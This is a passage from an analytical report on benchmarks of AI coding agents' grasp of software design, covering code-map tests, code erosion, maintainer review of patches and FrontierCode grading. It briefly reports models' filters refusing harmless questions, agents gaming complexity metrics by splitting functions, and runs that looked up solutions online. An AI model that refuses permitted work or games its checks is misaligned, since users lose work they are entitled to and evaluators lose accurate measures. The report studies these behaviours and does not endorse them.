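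Some of the missing half is due to the budget, because the models opened between 11 and 15 files on average and couldn't list the imports of files they hadn't read. Without the budget, a script that read every file and listed only the imports would score about 0.80, well above any of the models, so a team that wants to know its imports doesn't need an agent. Dependencies that a script can't easily extract are a better test of understanding, and the models' results on these were patchy. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all 19 of the dependencies that ran through the settings file, but so did the script that reads settings files first. Gemini 3.1 Pro found half of the 16 data flows, GPT-5.3-Codex found five, and the other four models found none. No model found more than 18% of the calls.

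That last figure may understate how much the models identified correctly, because the scoring requires an exact match. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reported that the file `cli.py` calls the function `run_pipeline` in `runner.py`, but it earned no credit because the correct entry names only the file. Sapunov reviewed 40 of that model's entries that were scored as wrong, and only two described a relationship that didn't exist. The most common mistake, at 45%, was confusing imports with calls, which the instructions had not clearly distinguished.

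### Finding the rules

The constraint scores are the most encouraging part of the benchmark. Constraints are harder to look up than imports, and none of the scripts found any. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.778, so it discovered most of the planted rules within 20 actions.

However, these scores depend heavily on how Sapunov worded the question and marked the answers. Every model scored zero with an earlier version of the instructions, which didn't explain each field or give worked examples. The later scores also use lenient matching, which ignores differences in how a model writes a file path. Under strict matching, all the models stay close to zero. Lenient matching seems a fairer way to measure understanding, but because of it, comparing the constraint column with the dependency column can't show that agents find rules more easily than imports. The scores also don't measure whether an agent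 that finds a rule will obey it in the next edit.

The new wording of the instructions also raised GPT-5.3-Codex's dependency score from 0.564 to 0.676, from just below the best script's score to well above it.

### Dropped components and kept notes

Sapunov had the agents submit a map every three actions, and some of the maps got worse over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.33 after nine actions and then left 12 correct dependencies out of its next map. Gemini 3 Flash tended to list only the three to five components it had looked at most recently. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never dropped a correct dependency.

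The earlier maps were still in the context window when this happened, so the model could have copied from them. Sapunov suspects that the weaker models treated each request as a fresh summary instead of an update. For someone relying on the map, the result is the same as if the model had forgotten, but a clearer instruction may be enough to fix it.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored much higher when its maps stayed in view. When Sapunov requested only one map, at the end, its score fell from 0.676 to 0.538, level with the script that opens files at random. In ordinary use nobody asks an agent for a map every three actions, so the lower score may be closer to an agent's actual understanding of the codebase when it starts editing. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping the maps in view made no difference to the dependency score but nearly doubled the constraint score. Asking an agent to maintain a written map as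 it explores takes little effort and seems worth trying, although two models tested on three programs are weak evidence for a general rule.

Sapunov also compared letting models explore the codebase with giving them all the files at once. GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher when it explored (0.676) than when it received all the files (0.457), perhaps because 27 or more files were too much to sort through. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower when it explored (0.469) than when it received everything (0.696). Its trouble was partly in choosing what to read, since its score rose to 0.561 when Sapunov gave it the files that GPT-5.3-Codex had opened. A codebase of a million lines won't fit in a context window, so how well a model explores matters most there.

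All these programs share one architecture and one language, with no separate documentation and none of the mess that builds up over years of human work. A larger limitation is that Sapunov has so far published scores only for building a first map, not for revising it. The benchmark can change a program midway and check whether the agent updates its map, which would come much closer to the trouble that Naur's group B had.

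### What a model represents and what it writes down

A written map is indirect evidence of what a model represents internally. A model might represent a dependency but leave it out of the map. This is quite plausible because models that opened similar numbers of files differed sixfold in reporting imports.

Research on much smaller problems shows one way it can happen. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. After each layer, they tested whether a probe, like those that Silva and colleagues trained, could read the correct answer from the model's hidden state, and whether the model itself could use that answer. To test the second, they copied the hidden state into another run of the model, in which the prompt contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

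In the main model, the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could typically read the answer long before the model could use it, with an average delay of 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth. In some runs the answer never became usable, and in others it did but later layers moved away from it. The model can therefore compute a correct intermediate result and still give a wrong output. The answer became readable at about the same depth in programs with a loop and in equivalent programs with the loop written out step by step, but the two diverged after that.

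Probes can also overstate an agent's understanding, because the model may never use the information they find. To exclude this, Silva and colleagues would have had to alter the model's hidden state and see whether the agent's edits changed. They did rule out the possibility that the probes had only learned the quirks of one set of tasks. Probes trained on one benchmark and tested on another told better states of the program from worse ones 63 to 78% of the time, compared with 71 to 84% on the original benchmark.

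Neither study looked for anything like an architecture. Sapunov's generator would suit a study that did, because it records every true dependency and researchers could train probes to detect these. Until someone does this, the evidence that agents represent architecture comes from what they write and do.

### Newer models on real codebases

*Theory of Code Space* has no scores for models from the second half of 2026, but *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a harder test of comprehension, does. Professional engineers wrote its 124 questions about large open-source programs, and about a third of the questions concern architecture. Many can't be answered by reading the code alone, so the agent has to run the software. One question is what sequence of connection attempts a mail server makes when the machine at the other end never responds. Experts list the facts that a correct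 answer must contain, around ten per question, and a separate model checks the agent's answer against the list. The agent fails a question if its answer omits any of these facts.

GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two models that led Sapunov's table, fully answered 32.6% and 31.2% of the questions on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 63.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 60.0% and GPT-6 Astra 59.1%. These three are effectively tied, since each score has a margin of error of about five points. Some newer models may be better than their scores suggest, because their security filters refused harmless questions and Scale Labs counted the refusals as failures. These percentages can't be converted into F1 scores, but the success rate nearly doubled in less than a year, so the newer models probably draw better maps too.

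An agent can fail a question even when it understands the program. One question asked why an email service sometimes forwarded replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 found that the database allowed two contacts to share a reply address, and it reproduced the fault by running the service with two such contacts. That would probably have satisfied a colleague, but the answer failed because the agent never tested what happens when no contact matches. Inconsistency is a more serious worry. Across all three parts of *SWE Atlas*, which also cover writing tests and restructuring code, Raghavendra and colleagues found that the share of tasks a leading agent passed on all three attempts was 30 to 50% lower than its average pass rate.

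Results are similar for the older models on questions that developers ask in the course of their work. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took 500 of these questions from public discussions of 50 projects, which averaged 1,200 files each, and marked the models' answers against facts from the reply that the developers had accepted. GPT-5.2 did best, with 62.7% of the available points. Across 20 models, the average score was 53.8% on architecture questions and 51.2% on questions about implementation details, so architecture doesn't seem to be a special weakness.

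Yang and colleagues also describe an "edit bias", in which a model asked how to get some behaviour from a program may propose rewriting the core code when changing a settings file would do. They also found that answers scored higher for clarity than for facts, with GPT-5.2 earning 84.7% of the clarity points and 60.3% of the factual ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because clarity was a single point that an answer lost only for serious incoherence or invention. Still, a reviewer who questions an agent about its code can't take fluency as a sign that the answer is correct.

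*ArchBench* (Adnan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the one platform devoted specifically to architecture, collects five tasks from earlier research, only one of which resembles mapping. That task asks which code files implement each element described in an architecture document. Three others involve generating services or components, and the fifth asks the model to write up a design decision and the reasons for it. Adnan and colleagues list dependency analysis among the areas still to add. They also concede that some of their metrics may miss architectural quality. For instance, *ArchBench* scores the write-ups of decisions by their textual similarity to a reference. If the reference said that `warn` should hold messages during a backup, a record saying that `warn` should drop them would share nearly all its words but describe the wrong design.

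### Memory, names and lookups

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models learn from reading code and how much they already remember about it. It asked four models the same 528 questions about ten well-known Python projects under different conditions. Without access to the code, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.56 out of 1. With the code but without any comments or documentation, they scored between 0.77 and 0.89. Restoring the documentation barely raised these scores, but it did help on a separate set of questions whose answers were in the documentation.

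So the models learn a lot by reading the code, but they can also guess fairly well without it. Another agent wrote the reference answers and no person checked them, so a high score shows that two agents explored the same code and described it the same way, but it doesn't show that the description is right.

Zhang and colleagues removed the comments but left the names, and a name like `validate_email_format` reveals what the function does. Models seem to rely on such cues. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), models predicted the final values of a program's variables. One mid-sized model, reasoning step by step, got 89% of the variables right under the language's usual rules and 39% when the researchers swapped the rules around. That model is now old, but *Theory of Code Space*, which uses file names like `mod_a.py`, is one of the few tests here where file names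 don't help the agents.

An agent may also manage without a map, written or in its hidden state, by looking up each dependency when it needs it. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) generated tasks such as passing a new piece of information down through a chain of function calls. Models without tools did worse as the number of functions grew to 200, but agents stayed close to perfect, often by writing a short script to trace the calls. An import missing from an agent's map therefore matters little if the agent searches before it edits, but a missing constraint matters more because the agent has no reason to search for a rule it doesn't suspect exists.

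Scripts helped much less when the agents had to compare meanings. Balepur and colleagues gave agents two classes (bundles of related code) that did mostly the same calculations, and asked them to move the shared code into a common parent class, leaving only the real differences. The researchers disguised the shared lines by renaming variables, reordering steps or writing 3*a* as *a* + *a* + *a*. Accuracy fell as the classes grew longer. Keeping the original variable names helped more than removing any other disguise, which again suggests that agents rely on names.

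The code was artificial, and a single surplus line counted as a failure. But how the agents failed matters for design. The program still behaved correctly in more than 90% of cases, and the agents usually failed by leaving shared logic duplicated in both classes. The fifty differently written warnings in the server-monitoring program pose the same problem. An agent asked to gather them into `warn` might well miss a few, and every test of the output would still pass.

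## What happens to the design when agents keep extending their own code?

The duplicated logic that agents left in Balepur and colleagues' test causes little trouble until someone has to change it. Most coding benchmarks end before that point, because they give an agent one task in a codebase that people designed and then grade the result. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them two to seven times, so each agent had to build on its own earlier design.

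### Five versions of a search tool

The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the files it has written so far, but not the conversation in which it wrote them. The specification describes only what a user could observe, such as the commands the program accepts and the output it prints. It doesn't name internal functions or files, because those names would reveal part of a design. The agent never sees the tests.

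One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. It has five checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for a regular expression, which is a pattern of characters.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Search by the structure of the code, so that a pattern like `print($X)` matches a call to `print` whatever the argument is.
4. Add more selective rules, and fix the matches automatically.
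5. Search Go, Rust and Java files too.

The quickest way to pass the first checkpoint is to look for file names ending in `.py` and write "python" directly into every result. An agent that does this in several places has to find and change them all at the second checkpoint, and again at the fifth. If it instead keeps one table of languages and their file endings, it only has to add two rows at the second checkpoint. The fifth checkpoint is harder because the third introduces structural search, which needs a parser for each language. An agent that gave all its parsers the same interface can plug in three more. Otherwise it has to work through every part of the program that treats languages differently.

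The agent isn't told what is coming, but the first specification contains a hint. Each search rule has an optional list of languages, and the only value allowed in it is "python". An experienced programmer would probably guess that other languages will be added later.

### Two measures of decline

Orlanski and colleagues track the quality of the code with two numbers. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. Each function then gets a mass:

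mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

The square root stops long functions from dominating the result just because they are long. The cutoff of 10 follows Radon, a popular tool for analysing Python code.

Suppose a program has one large function, with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and three small ones, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. A new feature needs six more branches. The agent can patch them into the large function or write a new function for them:

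| Program | Mass of the large function | Mass of the other functions | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 × √100 = 200 | 3 × 4 × √25 = 60 | 200 / 260 = 0.77 |
| Feature patched into the large function | 26 × √144 = 312 | 60 | 312 / 372 = 0.84 |
| Feature in a new function | 200 | 60 + 7 × √49 = 109 | 200 / 309 = 0.65 |

In the last row, erosion falls even though the large function is as bad as before. Erosion is a share, so a program's score can improve just because the rest of the program grows.

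*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code ÷ all lines

A line that does both counts once. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to detect the wasteful patterns, such as variables used only once and checks for empty lists that a loop would handle anyway.

### From 38 lines to 240

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models released up to spring 2026, and none completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This strict solve rate includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can cause every later checkpoint to fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the tests for new features counted, and 66.8% when only the core tests counted, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows outright.

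Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. The complexity of the worst function grew from 27.5 to 69.0.

One such function is the `main` that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a command-line tool called *forge*. At the first checkpoint, it had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, so its mass had grown from about 80 to 1,425. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. A single helper function could have handled all seven options.

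In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski describes agents as copying and pasting code instead of refactoring it (restructuring it without changing what it does). The verbosity figures fit that description, since duplication grew by 96% over the runs while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. In a later post, Orlanski found that Claude Opus 4.6 copied code and let it sprawl, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Both ended up with oversized functions.

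Training may explain some of the excess. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, cites evidence that the systems that score a model's answers during training tend to give longer answers higher scores, though that evidence comes from work that didn't look at code quality.

### A comparison with 473 human projects

To see whether this is normal for growing programs, Orlanski and colleagues also calculated erosion and verbosity for 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 commits (recorded changes) from each. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the human projects. Average verbosity was 0.44 in the agents' programs and 0.19 in the human projects. Erosion also grew about five times as fast in the agents' programs, by 0.026 per checkpoint compared with 0.005 per sampled commit in the human projects.

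Human code gets worse too. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects that had enough data, and verbosity rose in 68%, not far below the agents' 75.5%. So agents' code differs from human code mainly in how bloated it is and how fast it gets worse, and less in whether it gets worse.

The two groups also did different work. Many of the human projects are large and mature, and the changes between two sampled commits aren't equivalent to a new specification. The agents were told that satisfying the specification was "all you need to do", while people who contribute to a shared project usually expect someone to read their code. The comparison therefore shows that agents left to themselves write code that looks unlike maintained human code, but not that human programmers would have done better on these 36 problems, especially if given the same instructions.

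### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts that did ask for quality. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid oversized functions, long `if`/`else` ladders and needless checks. The "plan-first" prompt told it to plan, write a simple solution and then refactor. Each prompt ran once per model:

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict solve rate | Cost per checkpoint |
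|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Baseline | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Baseline | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Baseline | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
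| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

With the anti-slop prompt, two of the three models produced code with less erosion than the average human project. But the code still got worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points at each checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with cleaner code than it started with.

The strict solve rate fell in five of the six comparisons. GPT-5.5's drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is a difference of only 11 checkpoints out of 196, and one early error can account for several of them. The plan-first prompt slightly raised the core solve rate of all three models, so it's not clear that asking for clean code makes agents worse at writing code that works.

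Giving agents frequent measurements had a much larger effect than a prompt. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, measured the code after every turn in which an agent changed it, and sent the agent a list of the changed functions whose complexity was above 6. They tested this on 35 of the *SlopCodeBench* problems with four smaller models, in November 2026 or shortly before. Erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. A control group received the same general advice after each turn but no measurements, and its final erosion ranged from 0.046 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.696 for GPT-6 Luna.

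So the decline isn't inevitable, and a team could set up similar feedback with a hook. But agents could easily satisfy the request by cutting functions into pieces. When Chapados and colleagues took helper functions with only one caller and merged them back into that caller, in both groups, only 8 to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. Splitting a function can still be an improvement. They read the 20 largest reductions from two of the models, and in 17 of them the agent had divided the code into named concepts that someone could test separately.

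### The scores in November 2026

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes newer models. On 21 November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest strict solve rate at 16.3%, or 32 checkpoints, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. That is little progress for a period in which agents improved greatly at other programming tasks.

The scoring probably explains much of this. A program fails a checkpoint if it fails a single test, and some hidden tests check details that the specification only implies. In the search tool's third specification, for instance, an example fixes the order of certain matches, but no rule states it. Chapados and colleagues measured the fraction of tests that each program passed and found those scores close to the maximum. The newer models' programs may therefore be nearly right at most checkpoints but completely right at only a few, so a low strict rate is weak evidence of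 bad design.

The quality scores have changed more. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity was 0.158, below the human average of 0.19, but its erosion was 0.559, well above the human figure of 0.34. Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest erosion of the newer models, at 0.467. More computation seems to reduce erosion. Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 0.700 at medium effort to 0.495 at extra-high effort, for about four times the cost. Snorkel AI publishes only averages over all checkpoints, so we can't tell from the leaderboard whether the newer models' code still gets worse with each extension.

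### Do these numbers measure design?

Erosion and verbosity miss most of what the earlier sections called design. In the server-monitoring program, fifty scattered `print` statements and a single `warn` function can both have an erosion of zero. Silencing `warn` with an early `return` during repairs or extending the backup hold would barely change either number, although only the early `return` loses warnings for good. The two measures also don't capture which modules depend on which, whether a change breaks a design constraint, or whether the project's maintainers would accept the code. A benchmark called FrontierCode tries to assess the last of these.

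These measures can also give reasonable code a bad score. A function that picks one of thirty simple commands has a high complexity score but is easy to read. The popular machine-learning library *transformers* has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

It is also easy to improve the erosion score without improving the design. The large function in the worked example has 19 branches. Cutting it at arbitrary points into three functions with complexities of 7, 7 and 8 would lower the program's erosion from 0.77 to zero without removing any branches.

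Erosion is a crude measure, and it poorly predicted how programs would do at the next checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between erosion and the next pass rate (−0.018), and a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Other cutoffs and other ways of weighting length didn't change these results much.

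Chapados and colleagues ran a stronger test by changing the erosion and measuring the effect. Programs whose erosion stayed near zero passed no more hidden tests than the others. With complexity and test-coverage feedback combined, the estimated pass rate was 1.7 points lower, with a margin of error that just includes zero. The researchers expect simpler code to help in codebases of millions of lines, and it may, but their programs were far smaller and nobody has yet run the experiment at that scale.

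*Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (Sagenschneider, 2026) found a similar result over a longer sequence of changes. Claude Opus 4.8 added sixty business rules to one part of a web application, under two architectures and five sets of working conditions. In one architecture, an agent adds a rule by inserting a statement into an existing function. In the other, it writes a new function and connects it to a pipeline. The total complexity of the finished programs varied by only 7 to 20%, depending on how Sagenschneider measured it. The working conditions mainly changed where the complexity ended up, and did so much more in the architecture where rules go into existing functions. Agents worked faster and at lower cost in the more concentrated code, and understood it better. Sagenschneider develops the pipeline framework, so this result goes against the author's interest.

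All of this evidence is about agents, so it doesn't show whether a person would struggle with a 240-line `main`. The larger question of whether agents need tidy code at all also remains open.

### What an agent inherits from itself

Several studies have tested whether agents do worse when they build on their own work. In *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026), agents had to keep one program working through 5 to 15 rounds of changing and sometimes conflicting requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.0 out of 100, but it scored 76.7 when it started each round from a correct reference solution.

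Part of the gap comes from how runs are scored, though it looks like the effect of a poor foundation. Shen and colleagues stop a run at the first failed round and give no credit for the remaining rounds. An agent with a 77% chance of passing each round would pass two in a row only 59% of the time, even if its code never got any worse. They allowed four attempts, which offsets this to an unknown extent.

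Two other studies avoid the problem by giving agents the same task on two versions of a codebase. For *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of functions in real projects and had agents rewrite them, keeping only the rewrites that passed the project's existing tests. They then gave an agent the same follow-up task on the rewritten code and on the original human code. In results from June 2026, with older models such as GPT-5, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

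Complexity in the inherited code didn't explain the failures. The clearest signal in that code was a change in how it handled bad input, such as returning an empty value where the human version raised an error. The old tests didn't cover such cases, but the next task sometimes depended on them. Even so, Patel and colleagues used a model as a judge, and it attributed only about a fifth of the failures to these differences.

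*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), the more recent of the two studies, used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes both on top of the developers' code for the earlier changes and on top of their own. Their completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code, or 14.0 points lower if all the tests for earlier changes also had to pass.

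Pan and colleagues then separated the cases by whether the inherited code passed those earlier tests. In 68% of cases it didn't, and agents almost never repaired it. When it did pass, agents no longer did worse building on their own code. They succeeded on 56.6% of tasks when building on their own code and 54.3% when building on the developers' code, a difference that could be due to chance.

Pan and colleagues conclude that agents should make sure earlier tests still pass before they finish. That advice would have been hard to follow here, because the tests were hidden. Agents completed only about 43% of the first tasks, so a lot of the code they inherited had never been correct. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and two earlier changes may be too few for poor structure to matter.

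Broken behaviour and bad structure are also harder to separate than they appear in the statistics. One task was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which had dropped a function the library used. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole module, but the agent rewrote only the lines its task touched. The same agent then solved the next task when it started from the developer's code and failed when it started from its own. Pan and colleagues count this as a failed task, but the cause was a design decision, like the choice between one `warn` function and fifty `print` statements.

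## Would a project's maintainers accept agent-written code?

Tests could not settle whether the scheduling library should have one replacement function or several scattered edits. A project's maintainers normally make that judgement, since they are the programmers who look after a shared codebase, decide which changes to merge, and have to work with the resulting design. A change is *mergeable* if they would accept it, which takes more than passing the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates how often agent-written changes that pass the tests are also mergeable.

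### Passing the tests and passing a maintainer

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An issue counts as solved if the agent's proposed change, or patch, passes a set of automated tests. METR had four active maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and why. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

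Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

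Some of those patches had faults that the tests missed, such as failing to fix the issue or breaking other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

The tests erred mainly by passing patches that maintainers would reject. METR also had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

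METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write mergeable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after the first comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. Other conditions favoured the agents. The maintainers ignored missing tests, and the human fixes averaged only about 17 changed lines, so there were few opportunities for bad design.

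According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, all the frontier models the company tested had been trained on at least some of the benchmark's problems and solutions. This probably doesn't explain the gap METR found, because a model that had memorized the merged fix should have done well with maintainers too. But the models in METR's study are now at least a year old, so the study's results are a poor guide to current agents.

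### How FrontierCode grades a change

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented a benchmark that builds maintainers' standards into its grading. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

For every task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks each one as a blocker or a non-blocker. Failing a blocker would stop the merge, for example because the code behaves wrongly or the agent changed files it should have left alone. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability, which the maintainer wants but might not insist on. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocker, and otherwise earns the combined weight of the criteria it meets.

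| What the criteria cover | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs tests that the maintainer supplies. For open-ended tasks, a model first adapts them to the names the agent chose. |
| Damage to existing code, build and style rules | Runs commands in the project, which must finish without errors. |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail. |
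| Scope | Limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A model sometimes checks where in a file the changes fall. |
| Code quality | A model compares the diff with a criterion written in plain language. |

The check on the agent's own tests catches those that would pass even without the change. Suppose the operators of the server-monitoring program want the time at the start of every warning. A test that only checks whether a warning appears would pass on the old code too, so it can't show that the change worked. The requirement that tests fail on the old code is still easy to meet. If the agent adds a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there.

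The scope limits deal with a different habit, in which an agent fixes the bug and also tidies unrelated files. Those edits may be improvements, but someone has to check them, and each could break something.

Lu and colleagues also had each author test their own grading. Each author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference one to see whether it would pass.

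### Two streams that happened to be the same

One FrontierCode task is very similar to the `warn` example from the start of this report. It comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that puts "warning:" in front of a message and always sends it to standard error, the output channel that programs use to report problems. It then has to use this function for every warning in the codebase.

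One blocker concerns warnings that run over several lines. The two versions below, with invented messages, show the difference:

```cpp
// What the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "Disk check skipped.\n"
              << "Run it by hand before tonight's backup.\n";

// The pattern that Claude Opus 4.8 used
LOG_WARNING() << "Disk check skipped.\n";
std::cerr << "Run it by hand before tonight's backup.\n";
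```

In C++, `<<` sends text to a stream, and `std::cerr` is the stream for standard error. The first version sends both lines through `LOG_WARNING()`. The second sends only the first line through it and writes the other directly to standard error. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently chose the second pattern.

For now, the two versions print the same text in the same place. But if the maintainers later change `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a log file, the first line of this warning will go to the file while the second still appears on the screen. Someone who reads the log will then learn that the disk check didn't run, but not what to do about it.

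The program works correctly, but its design is at fault. `LOG_WARNING()`, like `warn`, is meant to keep the code that issues warnings from depending on where they go. In Claude Opus 4.8's version, every multi-line warning depends on that again.

The agent had some excuse, since its solution arguably followed the wording of the request but missed the purpose. It was told that warnings always go to standard error, and asked to use the new function wherever a message starts with "warning:", which the later lines don't. Calling `LOG_WARNING()` separately for each line would also have repeated the prefix. In an ordinary review, a maintainer might leave a comment and get a corrected version a few minutes later. FrontierCode gives the patch zero because it measures whether a patch is ready to merge as it stands, not how much work remains.

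### From 13.4% to 49.1%

The leading scores since June 2026 look like very fast progress:

| Date | Version and tasks | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1.0, 50 hardest tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| June 2026 | 1.0, 100 hardest tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| June 2026 | 1.0, all 150 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| October 2026 | 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| October 2026 | 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
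| November 2026 | 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

Anthropic reported the last figure when it released Claude Fable 5.2, and Cognition reported the others. The first and last rows are not comparable because the 13.4% covers only the hardest third of the original tasks. The same model scored 51.8% on the full set.

The tasks and the grading also changed. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines, on average, than those in version 1.1, an intermediate release. Cognition published scores for eight models on both 1.1 and 2.0. All eight did worse on 2.0, but by such different amounts that no single correction would convert one version's scores into the other's. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%.

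Versions 1.0 and 1.1 are more alike. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes sets of 100 and 150 tasks, the same sizes as before, and lists scores on the 100 hardest. If Cognition's 54.6% is also for that set, the best score rose from 34.3% to 54.6% between June and October. Runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution, also score zero in version 1.1, so the real improvement may have been slightly larger.

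A patch that passes every blocker can still lose points on the non-blockers, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the patches. The share of attempts that passed every blocker must be at least 49.1%, and is probably higher.

### The same bug in another place

Version 2.0 puts more emphasis on what Cognition calls *thoroughness*. Thoroughness criteria cover requirements for correct code that the request doesn't mention but that an agent could work out from the request and the existing code. For example, the bug described in the request may also exist in similar code. Suppose operators report that disk warnings name the wrong server. If backup warnings look up the name in the same faulty way, a thorough agent fixes both.

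Cognition says models struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. The lower scores on version 2.0 fit this but don't prove it, because the tasks also became larger.

Research on security fixes gives some outside support. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six complex vulnerabilities. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use. Wheeler reports in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* that when the repair involved several parts of the code, the models produced a complete fix with no harmful side effects only 26% of the time.

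Wheeler also describes a rebuttal by the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm found that some prompts had told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to run tests, so 26% is probably too low for ordinary use. It also found that 86% of the patches blocked the attack the researchers had supplied. Both figures could be roughly right, because an agent that isn't thorough can block the attack it was shown and leave a second route open.

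Some intentions can't be inferred, however. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that people wrote open-source issues for other people, and often settled the details in long discussions, so the written issue, the merged code and the tests may not match. FrontierCode's maintainers wrote their own task descriptions and criteria, which should reduce such mismatches, but the agent still works alone, and a benchmark with a single attempt can't give it credit for a good question. A good contributor who wasn't sure whether to fix the backup warnings might ask. In the earlier example of silencing servers under repair, asking who marks a repair as finished was part of the best answer.

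### Most of the work, and nothing accepted

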